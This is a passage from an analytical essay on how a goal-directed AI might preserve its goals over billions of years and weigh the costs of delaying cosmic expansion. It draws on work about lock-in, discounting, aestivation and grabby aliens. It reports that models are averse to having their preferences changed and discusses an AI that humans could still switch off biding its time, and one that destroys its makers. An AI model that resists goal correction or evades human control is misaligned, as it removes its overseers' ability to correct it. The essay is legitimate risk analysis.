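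In an online discussion of the paper, one critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. This seems right if her goal is about the wall. If she only wants to succeed at whatever she is aiming for, she loses nothing. Southan and colleagues have shown that rationality alone doesn't require an AI to protect its goal, but many of the goals that worry people are about the world, as Marian's is about the wall.

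There is slight evidence that current models also favor keeping their goals. *Utility Engineering* asked language models to rate futures in which one of their preferences had flipped. Larger models were more averse to losing their strong preferences. The study measured only stated preferences and did not show models resisting any actual change.

### Storing a goal for a billion years

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve and pursue a detailed set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They do not say how likely this is or whether it would be good. Their case rests on digital storage. Human institutions drift partly because their members die and their founders' intentions become unclear, but a digital mind can be copied exactly, and later generations could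 consult the original.

Keeping the data intact takes little redundancy. Suppose each bit in a petabyte of memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, which is roughly the error rate of ordinary computer memory. A system could store several copies of each bit and reset them to the majority value every day. Over a billion years, about 2 million bits would still be corrupted with three copies, but with five, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 10,000.

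The system would also need backups in different places. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, and the others replaced it within a day, the chance of losing all five at once during the billion years would be about 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each site, or 25 in all, would require a lot of hardware for everything a civilisation stores, but little for the few files that specify its goals.

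These figures assume that failures are independent and that somebody keeps supplying power and new hardware. A war or a faulty software update could hit every site on the same day. To have a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the AI would have to keep the risk of such a disaster below about 1 in 100 billion a year. Adding copies within the same system can't guarantee that, although spreading the sites over many stars would help.

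The argument was still unsettled shortly before *AGI and Lock-In* appeared. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this century could fix the course of the next billions of years, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and called his own main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-In* is much more thorough, but it is still an argument about technology that nobody has built.

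### How a perfectly stored goal could fail

An AI's behaviour can change even if it preserves the file that is supposed to produce that behaviour. If its goal is a separate piece of code, the AI can learn new facts without changing the goal. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can change, and a trained network may be similar. The AI could periodically restart from a saved copy of its whole mind, or ask that copy to review its decisions. However, a copy that remembers nothing of the last million years may struggle to judge those decisions.

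Reflection could change the AI's behaviour even if the wording of its goal stayed the same. Suppose an AI committed to maximising pleasure finds a persuasive argument that a new kind of mind would feel twice as much pleasure for the same energy. If the AI accepts the argument only because of a flaw in its reasoning, every copy will share the flaw and approve the switch to the new minds. The AI could forbid philosophical thinking, but new technology keeps raising philosophical questions. For example, a paperclip maximiser that learns to simulate worlds has to decide whether simulated paperclips count.

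Experiments on current models show that errors can pass from one agent to the next. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise the profits of a simulated hedge fund while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal, apart from small fluctuations. But when other models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several also departed from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift across the tests. In one version of the experiment, most models invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited.

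Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that it levelled off in long conversations and that reminding the model of its goal reduced it. Both studies concern instructions followed over dozens of steps or turns, so they can't establish a rate of drift over a million years. Still, voting among copies can't correct an error they all inherited from a common predecessor, because it only corrects mistakes that most copies don't share.

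Distance makes it harder to correct changes in an AI's goals. A message to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, so the goals of a branch there could change long before the original AI found out. If cosmic expansion later carried a branch out of reach, no correction could ever arrive. Branches that began with identical goals might end up competing for resources. A rival civilisation could also destroy an AI that had guarded perfectly against internal change, so lock-in on this scale seems to require either a dominant power or very strong defences.

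### Would patient agents come to own everything?

Even if most AIs lost their long-range goals, competition might favour the ones that kept them. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long Views Are Coming* that competition will eventually produce agents that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these agents will come to dominate. His *Long Views Are Competitive* suggests that humans neglect the long run partly because each child shares only half of a parent's genes and so gets only half as much of the parent's attention. An exact copy of an AI would share all of its goals, so AIs that copy themselves would not have this reason to neglect the long run.

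Saving is the simplest way for patience to win. Suppose two AIs start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. One spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other spends 3%, so their fortunes grow by 4% and 2%. After 1,000 years, the ratio between them is

(1.04 / 1.02)^1000 ≈ 270 million

The thrifty AI would own about 87% of their combined wealth after a century. Even if it began with a millionth of its rival's wealth, it would catch up in about 710 years. In simple growth models where people differ only in their constant discount rates, the most patient eventually own everything. Among humans, death weakens this effect because a patient person's heirs may be spendthrifts, but an AI that could preserve its goals would not have that problem.

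The example assumes that both AIs survive, stick to their spending rates and lose nothing to taxes, theft or conquest. It also assumes they earn the same return however rich they become. A hyperbolic discounter might abandon its savings plan, and a patient AI with a resource-satiable goal might have no reason to save so much. An impatient AI could also spend its money on weapons and take the patient one's savings.

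The 5% return could not last over cosmic timescales either. At 4% net growth, wealth multiplies by about 10^17 in 1,000 years. If the thrifty AI started out using as much energy as humanity does today, and its energy use grew in proportion to its wealth, it would need the output of more than 5,000 Suns by then. After another 1,000 years, it would need far more stars than the Virgo Supercluster contains.

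This limits how much patience saving can select for. In a standard model where satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, an agent spends a share of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. The winner in the example would therefore discount at about 1% a year and give almost no weight to the year one million. A rival that discounted at 0.1% would overtake it, but the advantage of even more patience soon becomes tiny. An AI that didn't discount at all would need about 14,500 years to become a million times richer than one that discounted at 0.1%, and at a 5% return its wealth would have to grow by a factor of about 10^307 by then. Saving might favour AIs that plan for centuries, but growth would run out long before those that plan for billions of years gained a significant further advantage.

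Competition might also end sooner. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each, in principle, stop competitive pressure from determining how the world develops. Any of these could protect an impatient AI from being outgrown by a patient one. If a patient AI were already ahead, they could also help it keep its lead.

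## What could be gained in the far future, and what would delay cost?

A patient AI with a goal that more resources would always advance would have a use for everything its probes could reach. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts of power. The Sun emits about 30 trillion times as much, the Milky Way emits about 100 billion times as much as the Sun, and the galaxies still within reach of Earth emit roughly a billion times as much as the Milky Way. These estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), which calculates how much of the cosmos a civilisation starting here could ever affect.

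### The reachable universe

Space is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. In the standard cosmological model, which Ord uses, the distance between galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will eventually double every 12 billion years. The distance to a far galaxy therefore grows while a probe travels toward it, and if the galaxy is far enough away at the start, even light can never reach it.

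A light signal leaving Earth today can only reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. Ord calls this sphere the affectable universe. It sets an upper limit on the reachable universe, because probes have to travel more slowly than light. Probes that averaged a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far in every direction and reach a thousandth as many galaxies.

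Each year of delay takes about one light year off the radius of the sphere. Since volume varies with the cube of the radius, the share lost in a year is about

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or an average of about three galaxies a year. Longer delays increase the loss, but it remains small for a surprisingly long time.

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
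|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but 55 galaxies |

The last 55 galaxies are the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the neighbours that gravity binds to it. The percentages hardly change for slower probes, down to about 2% of the speed of light.

Most of this prize is also very far in the future. Even at close to the speed of light, probes would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and about 60 billion to reach 90% of them. An AI that discounted the future exponentially by one part in a billion each year would give a galaxy reached in 30 billion years about a ten-trillionth of its full weight. To care much about the typical reachable galaxy, it would need a discount rate closer to one part in 30 billion per year.

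It is unclear how much of the matter in these galaxies an AI could use. Ord notes that about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or thin gas between galaxies. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. An AI that learned to use black holes this way could get at least fifty times as much energy from a star as it would by collecting the star's light.

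The limit on reach depends on dark energy, the unexplained component of the universe that drives the acceleration. The ratio of its pressure to its energy density is called *w*, and the standard model sets it at exactly −1. When Ord wrote, the best estimates put *w* within about 10% of −1. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the limit still holds in roughly the same form. If *w* is below −1, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a patient AI would have much less time than the table shows. If *w* is above −1/3, there is no limit on how many galaxies a probe can eventually reach, and an AI would lose less by waiting.

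### Launching probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked how hard it would be to send probes to every galaxy within range. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and automate any task that people can do. Under those assumptions, they worked through a plan that uses only the Solar System's resources.

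The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, launch the material into space and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam energy back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit, that the collectors are one-third efficient, that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors. Each batch adds energy for mining, so the work speeds up. Under these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

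Dismantling Mercury would provide the material for a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, each averaging about half a millimetre thick if made of iron. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes.

The swarm then powers the launch of probes. Each carries a "replicator", a machine that can land on an asteroid, build copies of itself and eventually build a new swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a replicator could weigh 30 grams, including the AI that controls it. They point out that an acorn weighing about a gram can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns. Their upper bound is a 1980 design that weighs 500 tonnes.

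Electromagnetic guns or lasers in the Solar System accelerate the probes, so the probes need fuel only to slow down. But a rocket's starting mass rises steeply with the speed it has to lose. A fission rocket would need a starting mass of about 31 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes to stop it from 80% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each speed to a different kind of rocket.

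| Speed (share of light speed) | Rocket for slowing down | Launch mass | Galaxies reached | Launch energy, as time at full swarm output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes |

The six hours in the paper's title is how long the swarm would have to run to meet the highest of these energy requirements. With the 500-tonne replicator, it would have to run for roughly 900 to 11,400 years. A delay of 11,400 years would lose only about two millionths of the reachable universe, by Ord's figure.

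The totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and assume that probes coast. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe that starts at half the speed of light and coasts reaches about 4 billion light years, while Ord's method gives about 8 billion for one that maintains that speed. A fleet could get closer to 8 billion by stopping along the way to refuel and accelerate again.

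On arrival, a replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. The whole expansion would therefore take only two or three generations of copying, which gives goals less opportunity to drift than a long chain of successors would.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes they would have to launch for one to survive is

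R = e^(dAρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area that the probe presents to the dust, and *ρ* is the density of dangerous grains. With a probe one square centimetre across the front, they get about 31 for the most distant galaxies and allow for 40. But the density is in the exponent, so ten times as much dust would raise the number to more than 700 trillion for each of those galaxies. Slower probes would cope much better, at the price of reaching fewer galaxies.

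The plan is evidence that such an expansion is possible under known physics, but it gives little indication of when anyone could build a 30-gram machine that works after billions of years in space. A superintelligence might find a better design, or discover an obstacle that nobody has thought of.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* puts the cost of delay in terms of human lives. It considers only the Virgo Supercluster, with its 10^13 stars. Bostrom takes an estimate that advanced technology could get 10^42 computing operations per second out of each star, and another that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. Dividing the total by the amount each mind needs gives

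(10^13 × 10^42) / 10^17 = 10^38

simulated people living at once. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. With 10 billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 potential lives a second.

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny share of what they offer, compared with all of it if a catastrophe ended civilisation. He calculates that cutting existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's later figures strengthen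 the case for waiting, since the reachable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1%. In his earlier book *The precipice*, Ord (2020) had used the same yearly loss to reject what he called "a grand strategy of haste".

Bostrom's conclusion assumes that a good outcome counts equally whenever it occurs and whoever enjoys it. Someone who cares only about people alive today has a stronger reason to hurry, because those people will die of old age if the technology comes too late. Bostrom thinks such a person would have to weigh the risk of those deaths against the risk of a catastrophe.

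The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants paperclips instead of happy lives. Suppose it has a probability *p* of success if it starts its expansion now and *p′* if it first waits *T* years. If it doesn't discount the future, waiting is better whenever

p′ / p > 1 + T / 5 billion

which is a good approximation for delays of up to tens of millions of years. For a century, the right-hand side exceeds 1 by two parts in 100 million. An AI with a 50% chance of success today should therefore wait a hundred years if that would raise its chance to anything above 50.000001%.

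By contrast, an AI that discounts at 1% a year loses about 63% of the value of everything it hopes to gain if it waits a century, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. To make up for this, waiting would have to multiply its chance of success by about 2.7. If it already has a 50% chance, no improvement is enough, because even certain success a century later is worth less to it than a 50% chance now.

| Annual discount rate | Value lost by waiting a century | Value lost by waiting a million years |
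|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| One part in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| One part in a million | 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | practically all |
| 1% | 63% | practically all |

The two AIs would also differ in which resources they value most. The one that discounts at 1% gives almost no weight to other galaxies, so the 63% it loses is mostly the value of resources near Earth, such as the swarm it could build from Mercury. A hyperbolic discounter is harder to classify. With *k* = 0.01 a year, a century's delay halves the value of an immediate reward but reduces the value of a reward already a million years away by only about 0.01%. Such an AI might rush to secure the Solar System and then expand beyond it with less urgency.

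Waiting can increase the number of galaxies an AI eventually reaches, as well as its chance of success. Because the number of galaxies within range depends on the cube of speed, making probes faster by one part in 15 billion would compensate for a year's delay. Larger improvements could justify much longer waits. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, antimatter probes reach about 36 times as many galaxies as fission probes. An AI that waited 10 billion years for antimatter technology, and lost 80% of the reachable galaxies in the meantime, would still reach about seven times as many as it would by sending fission probes today.

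Cosmic expansion would rarely determine when a patient AI acts, because other risks are so much larger. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of being switched off or destroyed would reduce the AI's expected gain by about 1% over a century, which is 500,000 times the loss from expansion. The risk of rivals taking the resources first could also outweigh that loss. Miller and Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AI might be reluctant to spend the few nanoseconds needed to edit its own goals is hard to reconcile with these numbers. A delay of five nanoseconds would lose about 3 parts in 10^26 of the reachable universe, so almost any benefit from the edit would justify it.

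Whether waiting raises the chance of success depends on the AI's position. An AI that already controlled the Solar System could launch its probes using a few hours of the swarm's energy and keep improving the design afterwards. It would have little reason to wait unless it feared that the first probes carried a mistake it couldn't correct later. An AI that humans could still switch off might gain a great deal from a few more years of preparation, as long as humans weren't getting better at controlling it in the meantime.

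### Waiting for a colder universe

So far, waiting has been a drawback that an AI might accept for the sake of something else, but *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) argues that waiting could itself bring an enormous gain. The paper proposes the aestivation hypothesis (aestivation means sleeping through a hot season) to explain why astronomers see no aliens. The hypothesis would apply equally to an AI from Earth that wanted to do as much computing as possible.

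The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. A computer can avoid many erasures by working in reversible steps, but it still has to correct errors, and clearing them erases bits. The coldest surroundings widely available are the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin, set by faint radiation that the accelerating expansion produces.

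At that point, each unit of energy could erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Earth's mass-energy could then power more computation than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe could now.

This factor is an upper limit. At the lowest temperatures, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably in such cold. Sandberg and colleagues also consider starting at 10^−8 kelvin, below which they expect quantum effects to become the main source of errors. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain by then would be a factor of about 270 million.

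An AI that did not expand during those 270 billion years would lose more than it gained, because it would be left with only 55 galaxies out of 20 billion, a loss by a factor of about 360 million if all galaxies count equally. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect a civilisation to expand first, secure its raw materials and then go dormant. They think it could leave the stars burning in the meantime, since fusion uses so little of their mass.

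Only an extremely patient AI would wait for the full gain. Over 1.4 trillion years, an exponential discount rate of one part in 20 billion per year is enough to cancel a factor of 10^30. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an AI could avoid this loss by pausing. If it discounted according to the time it experienced, it could switch itself off for a trillion years without valuing the gain any less. Pausing would not help an AI that discounted by calendar time.

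Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's principle but reject the conclusion. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer's memory and into something else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed the entropy must go into the background radiation, but Bennett and colleagues point out that the universe has many other places to put it.

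Take a hot block of metal and a cold one. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasures and deposit the entropy in the cold block. This can continue until both blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits that any such store of matter can erase is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is its present entropy and S_max is the most it could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula. The AI can perform these erasures today or in a trillion years and will get the same number, and using them now doesn't reduce what it can do later with a colder sky.

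Waiting would pay only once the AI had brought all accessible matter under control and run it down to a uniform temperature. The sole remaining source of power would then be the difference between that matter and the sky. For matter with heat capacity *C* at temperature T_R, against a sky at temperature *T*, Bennett and colleagues find that the number of erasures is

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

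If the matter is at 300 kelvin, a sky one thousand times colder than today's allows about 1,050 times as many erasures. An AI that kept drawing power as the sky cooled would waste almost all of this gain, so at that stage it should wait for the sky to cool and then use the temperature difference once. It could still postpone this wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large container and storing more entropy in it.

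The rebuttal seems right about the present universe, which is very far from a uniform temperature. Its treatment of the distant future is less secure, because Bennett and colleagues use a simple model that leaves out the falling density of the background radiation. They acknowledge that this omission could undermine both their conclusions and those of Sandberg and colleagues.

The dispute over when an AI should compute has little effect on when it should gather resources. In Sandberg and colleagues' scenario, civilisations expand before they sleep. Bennett and colleagues see the cooling sky as a further reason to take control of as much matter as possible, because an AI could build containers for radiation even from cold, inert matter that would otherwise be useless.

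## What would an AI conclude about other civilisations?

An AI from Earth can use the 20 billion galaxies within reach only if nobody else takes them first. Before it plans for a galaxy that its probes would reach in 10 billion years, it has to estimate how many other civilisations will want that galaxy, when they set out and how fast they travel. Telescope observations can't settle this, because light from a galaxy a billion light years away left a billion years ago, and a civilisation that arose there since then would be invisible from Earth.

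### The Fermi question

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has so many stars that it would seem likely to hold many civilisations, even if the chance of intelligent life at each star is small. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that a civilisation moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

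People usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The factors in the Drake equation are the number of stars formed each year, the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of these planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and how many years such a civilisation lasts. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

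"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example that multiplies nine made-up factors to get the chance that a star produces a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10^−44. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

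The real uncertainty is far greater, mainly because nobody knows how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. This gives N a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. Before considering that we have found no other civilisations, they get a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Failed searches of nearby stars raise these figures by only a few percentage points. If the lack of settlement in our part of the galaxy is also good evidence, they rise to 99.6% and 85%.

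These percentages depend on judgements about how to express ignorance. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) starts from a more abstract prior and estimates an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, but other assumptions give anything from 1.4% to 47%. An AI would have to make similar judgements unless it learned how life begins.

The silence might also worry an AI because it could mean that many civilisations have tried to expand and something always stopped them. Sandberg and colleagues find little support for this. In their calculation, the silence lowers the median estimate of how often life arises by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of two at most. The estimate of how often life arises falls the most because it is the most uncertain, and it concerns a step that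 Earth has already passed.

### Grabby aliens

The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations exist at one time. An AI planning for billions of years also needs to know when others will appear and how far they will spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) offers a model of this. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily in every direction, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents civilisations like ours from arising there, and loses territory only to another grabby civilisation.

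The model has three parameters. Two of them, *n* and *k*, give the chance that a grabby civilisation has appeared in a galaxy-sized region by time *t* after the Big Bang, if no other has reached the region first:

(t / k)^n

The third is the speed at which all grabby civilisations expand. Hanson and colleagues estimate each parameter from something that humans can observe.

The power *n* comes from the physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 idea of hard steps. Suppose that advanced life requires *n* evolutionary steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time T is then proportional to T^n. With six steps, doubling the time a planet stays habitable multiplies the chance by 64, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by a million. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, since a cell usually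 needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

On a planet that completes the sequence, the hard steps and the time left over at the end should all have about the same average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives about 5 intervals, and subtracting the one left over at the end suggests about 4 hard steps. The same calculation using the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues adopt *n* = 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

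This power law makes humans look strangely early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last two thousand times as long. If their planets can host advanced life, nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future, on planets with far more time to complete the steps. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, today falls within the earliest 1% of dates at which advanced life appears, in almost every version of the calculation.

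Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared early in the universe's history by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, civilisations like ours can arise only before then, while some regions are still empty. They fix *k* by treating the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a typical date for a grabby civilisation to start.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none in the sky. A territory that grew slowly would lag far behind its own light, and we would see it as a patch much larger than the full Moon. Few observers would see a territory growing at nearly the speed of light, because it would reach them soon after its light did.

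With these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density that Hanson and colleagues use, those territories are about 370 million to 2.5 billion light years across. Even the largest would fill less than a thousandth of the sphere that a light signal from Earth could still reach. If the model is right, an AI that planned for 20 billion galaxies would have planned for at least a thousand times too many.

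### Civilisations that stay quiet

In many explanations of the silence, civilisations don't expand in this way. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that exponential growth can't be sustained, so the civilisations that last grow slowly and we wouldn't notice them. Other researchers propose that civilisations hide, or that they lie dormant until the universe is colder. If so, an AI might travel a long way to a galaxy that looks unused and find that it belongs to another civilisation.

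A behaviour that explains the silence has to be almost universal. If 99% of civilisations hid or destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still fill the galaxy. Hanson and colleagues use the same point to defend their assumption that some civilisations expand. On Earth, species and cultures have repeatedly spread into empty territory, whatever their members' motives. Even if very few civilisations do the same in space, those few will hold most of it.

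Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, consider civilisations that die young. They assume a million Earth-like planets in the galaxy, each habitable for 5 billion years and each certain to produce one technological civilisation. The expected number alive at any time is then

N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000

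so if we are the only one now, the average lifespan L can't be much more than 5,000 years. They present this as an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, and it is very sensitive to them. If only one planet in a hundred produces a civilisation, the bound rises to 500,000 years. It also leaves little room for exceptions, since one civilisation in 200,000 that survived for a billion years would bring the average up to 5,000 years by itself. And the death of a civilisation might not stop an expansion. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* points out that an AI could destroy its makers and then expand on its own account.

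Whether AIs would want to expand is also disputed. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports an argument by Sergey Popov that civilisations will leave major decisions to rational AIs, which may see no point in galactic expansion if prestige and romance are the main reasons for it. Ivliev replies that an AI could have sober reasons to expand, such as keeping backups and making scientific observations, and that expansion would take few resources. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star system within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be a billion within a few million years.

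This argument supports placing backups around many stars better than it supports claiming every galaxy. An AI with a resource-satiable goal might stop after a few thousand probes. One with a resource-hungry goal could use far more, and Popov's argument gives it no reason to stop.

Ivliev infers from the absence of probes that no old civilisation within range ever reached this stage. That seems too confident, because Ivliev also expects the probes to be small and hard to notice. Vidal and colleagues stress that people have barely begun to search the Solar System for them. They cite work suggesting that even on Earth, traces of an industrial civilisation more than 4 million years old would probably not have survived in detectable form.

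The lack of radio signals is weak evidence too. Civiletti (2025), in *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI*, puts the chance of detecting one civilisation's signals at about 0.6 δ/R, where R is the radius of the Milky Way and δ is the distance between its first and last signals. A civilisation that broadcasts for 1,000 years produces a shell of signals 1,000 light years thick. In a galaxy with a radius of 50,000 light years, that shell has about a 1.2% chance of passing Earth now. With 100 such civilisations, we would still have a 30% chance of hearing nothing, even with perfect receivers.

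Hanson and colleagues accept that quiet civilisations may exist, but find that they must greatly outnumber grabby ones for us to have had neighbours. With *n* = 6, we should expect another civilisation to have existed at some time in our galaxy only if fewer than one in 10,000 becomes grabby. Quiet neighbours would therefore be a bad sign for an AI that aimed to expand, because they would suggest that few civilisations manage to do so.

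### What one early date can show

The grabby model relies on treating humanity as typical, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. The self-sampling assumption is that we should reason as though we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group. The self-indication assumption is that we should instead reason as though we were picked from all possible observers, which favours theories on which more observers in our situation exist.

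The Center on Long-Term Risk rebuilt the grabby model with a wider range of possibilities and applied both assumptions. With self-indication, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1%. With self-sampling among civilisations at our stage, the method Hanson and colleagues implicitly use, it was 85%, or between 64% and 92% with other starting estimates. The rebuilt model therefore did not reproduce their conclusion, even with their own method.

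The difference arises because a deadline is only one explanation of our early date. Perhaps planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life, in which case most civilisations arise around stars like the Sun and our date is fairly ordinary. Hanson and colleagues think this requires life to follow a path much like Earth's, whereas life might also arise on ocean worlds, where many of the supposed obstacles don't apply. If planets around small stars certainly can support advanced life, self-sampling also implies that grabby civilisations probably exist. An AI could use telescopes to investigate whether these planets can support it, so it might eventually have much better evidence than we do.

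An AI's conclusions about other civilisations could depend as much on its decision theory as on its evidence. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) compares three possibilities for the 10^22 stars in the observable universe.

- If a civilisation appears once in every 10^10 stars, there should be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us.
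- At one in every 10^20 stars, there should be about 100, and it wouldn't be very surprising that none has arrived.
- At one in every 10^30 stars, we are almost certainly alone.

A large enough universe would contain 10^10 times as many copies of us if civilisations arose at a rate of one in 10^20 as it would at one in 10^30. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers the two rates equally likely and follows functional decision theory. It chooses for all its copies at once, so its choice affects vastly more paperclips if civilisations are common, and it will act as though they are. This assumes that it values paperclips equally wherever they are, including those its copies make in places it can never visit. A maximiser with the same goal and evidence that followed causal decision theory and reasoned by self-sampling could instead plan for an empty universe.

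### Space that others would settle anyway

Finnveden then simulates how much of the universe would be left for Earth if civilisations are as common as self-indication suggests. In the simulation, every expanding civilisation sends out probes at 80% of the speed of light and keeps whatever it reaches first. The median chance that an Earth-like planet produces such a civilisation is about 4 in 10^17. Self-indication raises this estimate to the point where it starts to be surprising that none has reached us. Civilisations from roughly 1.7 × 10^16 planets could have arrived by now, so we should have expected about 0.7 arrivals, and the odds of having had none are about even.

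On average, probes from Earth would find 95% of the space they could reach already occupied. Of the 5% they did get, others would eventually have settled 64% if Earth had sent no probes, and the other 36% would have stayed empty. Finnveden rounds these figures to 70% and 30% in his summary. The share that others would have settled ranges from about 50% to 80% in the variations he tried, but in a later discussion he would only say it was between 30% and 95%. All the estimates assume that travel between galaxies is possible.

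How much this matters to an AI depends on what it thinks of its rivals. If a region of space is worth *v* to the AI in its own hands and *a* in the hands of others, its average gain from taking a region is

v − 0.64a

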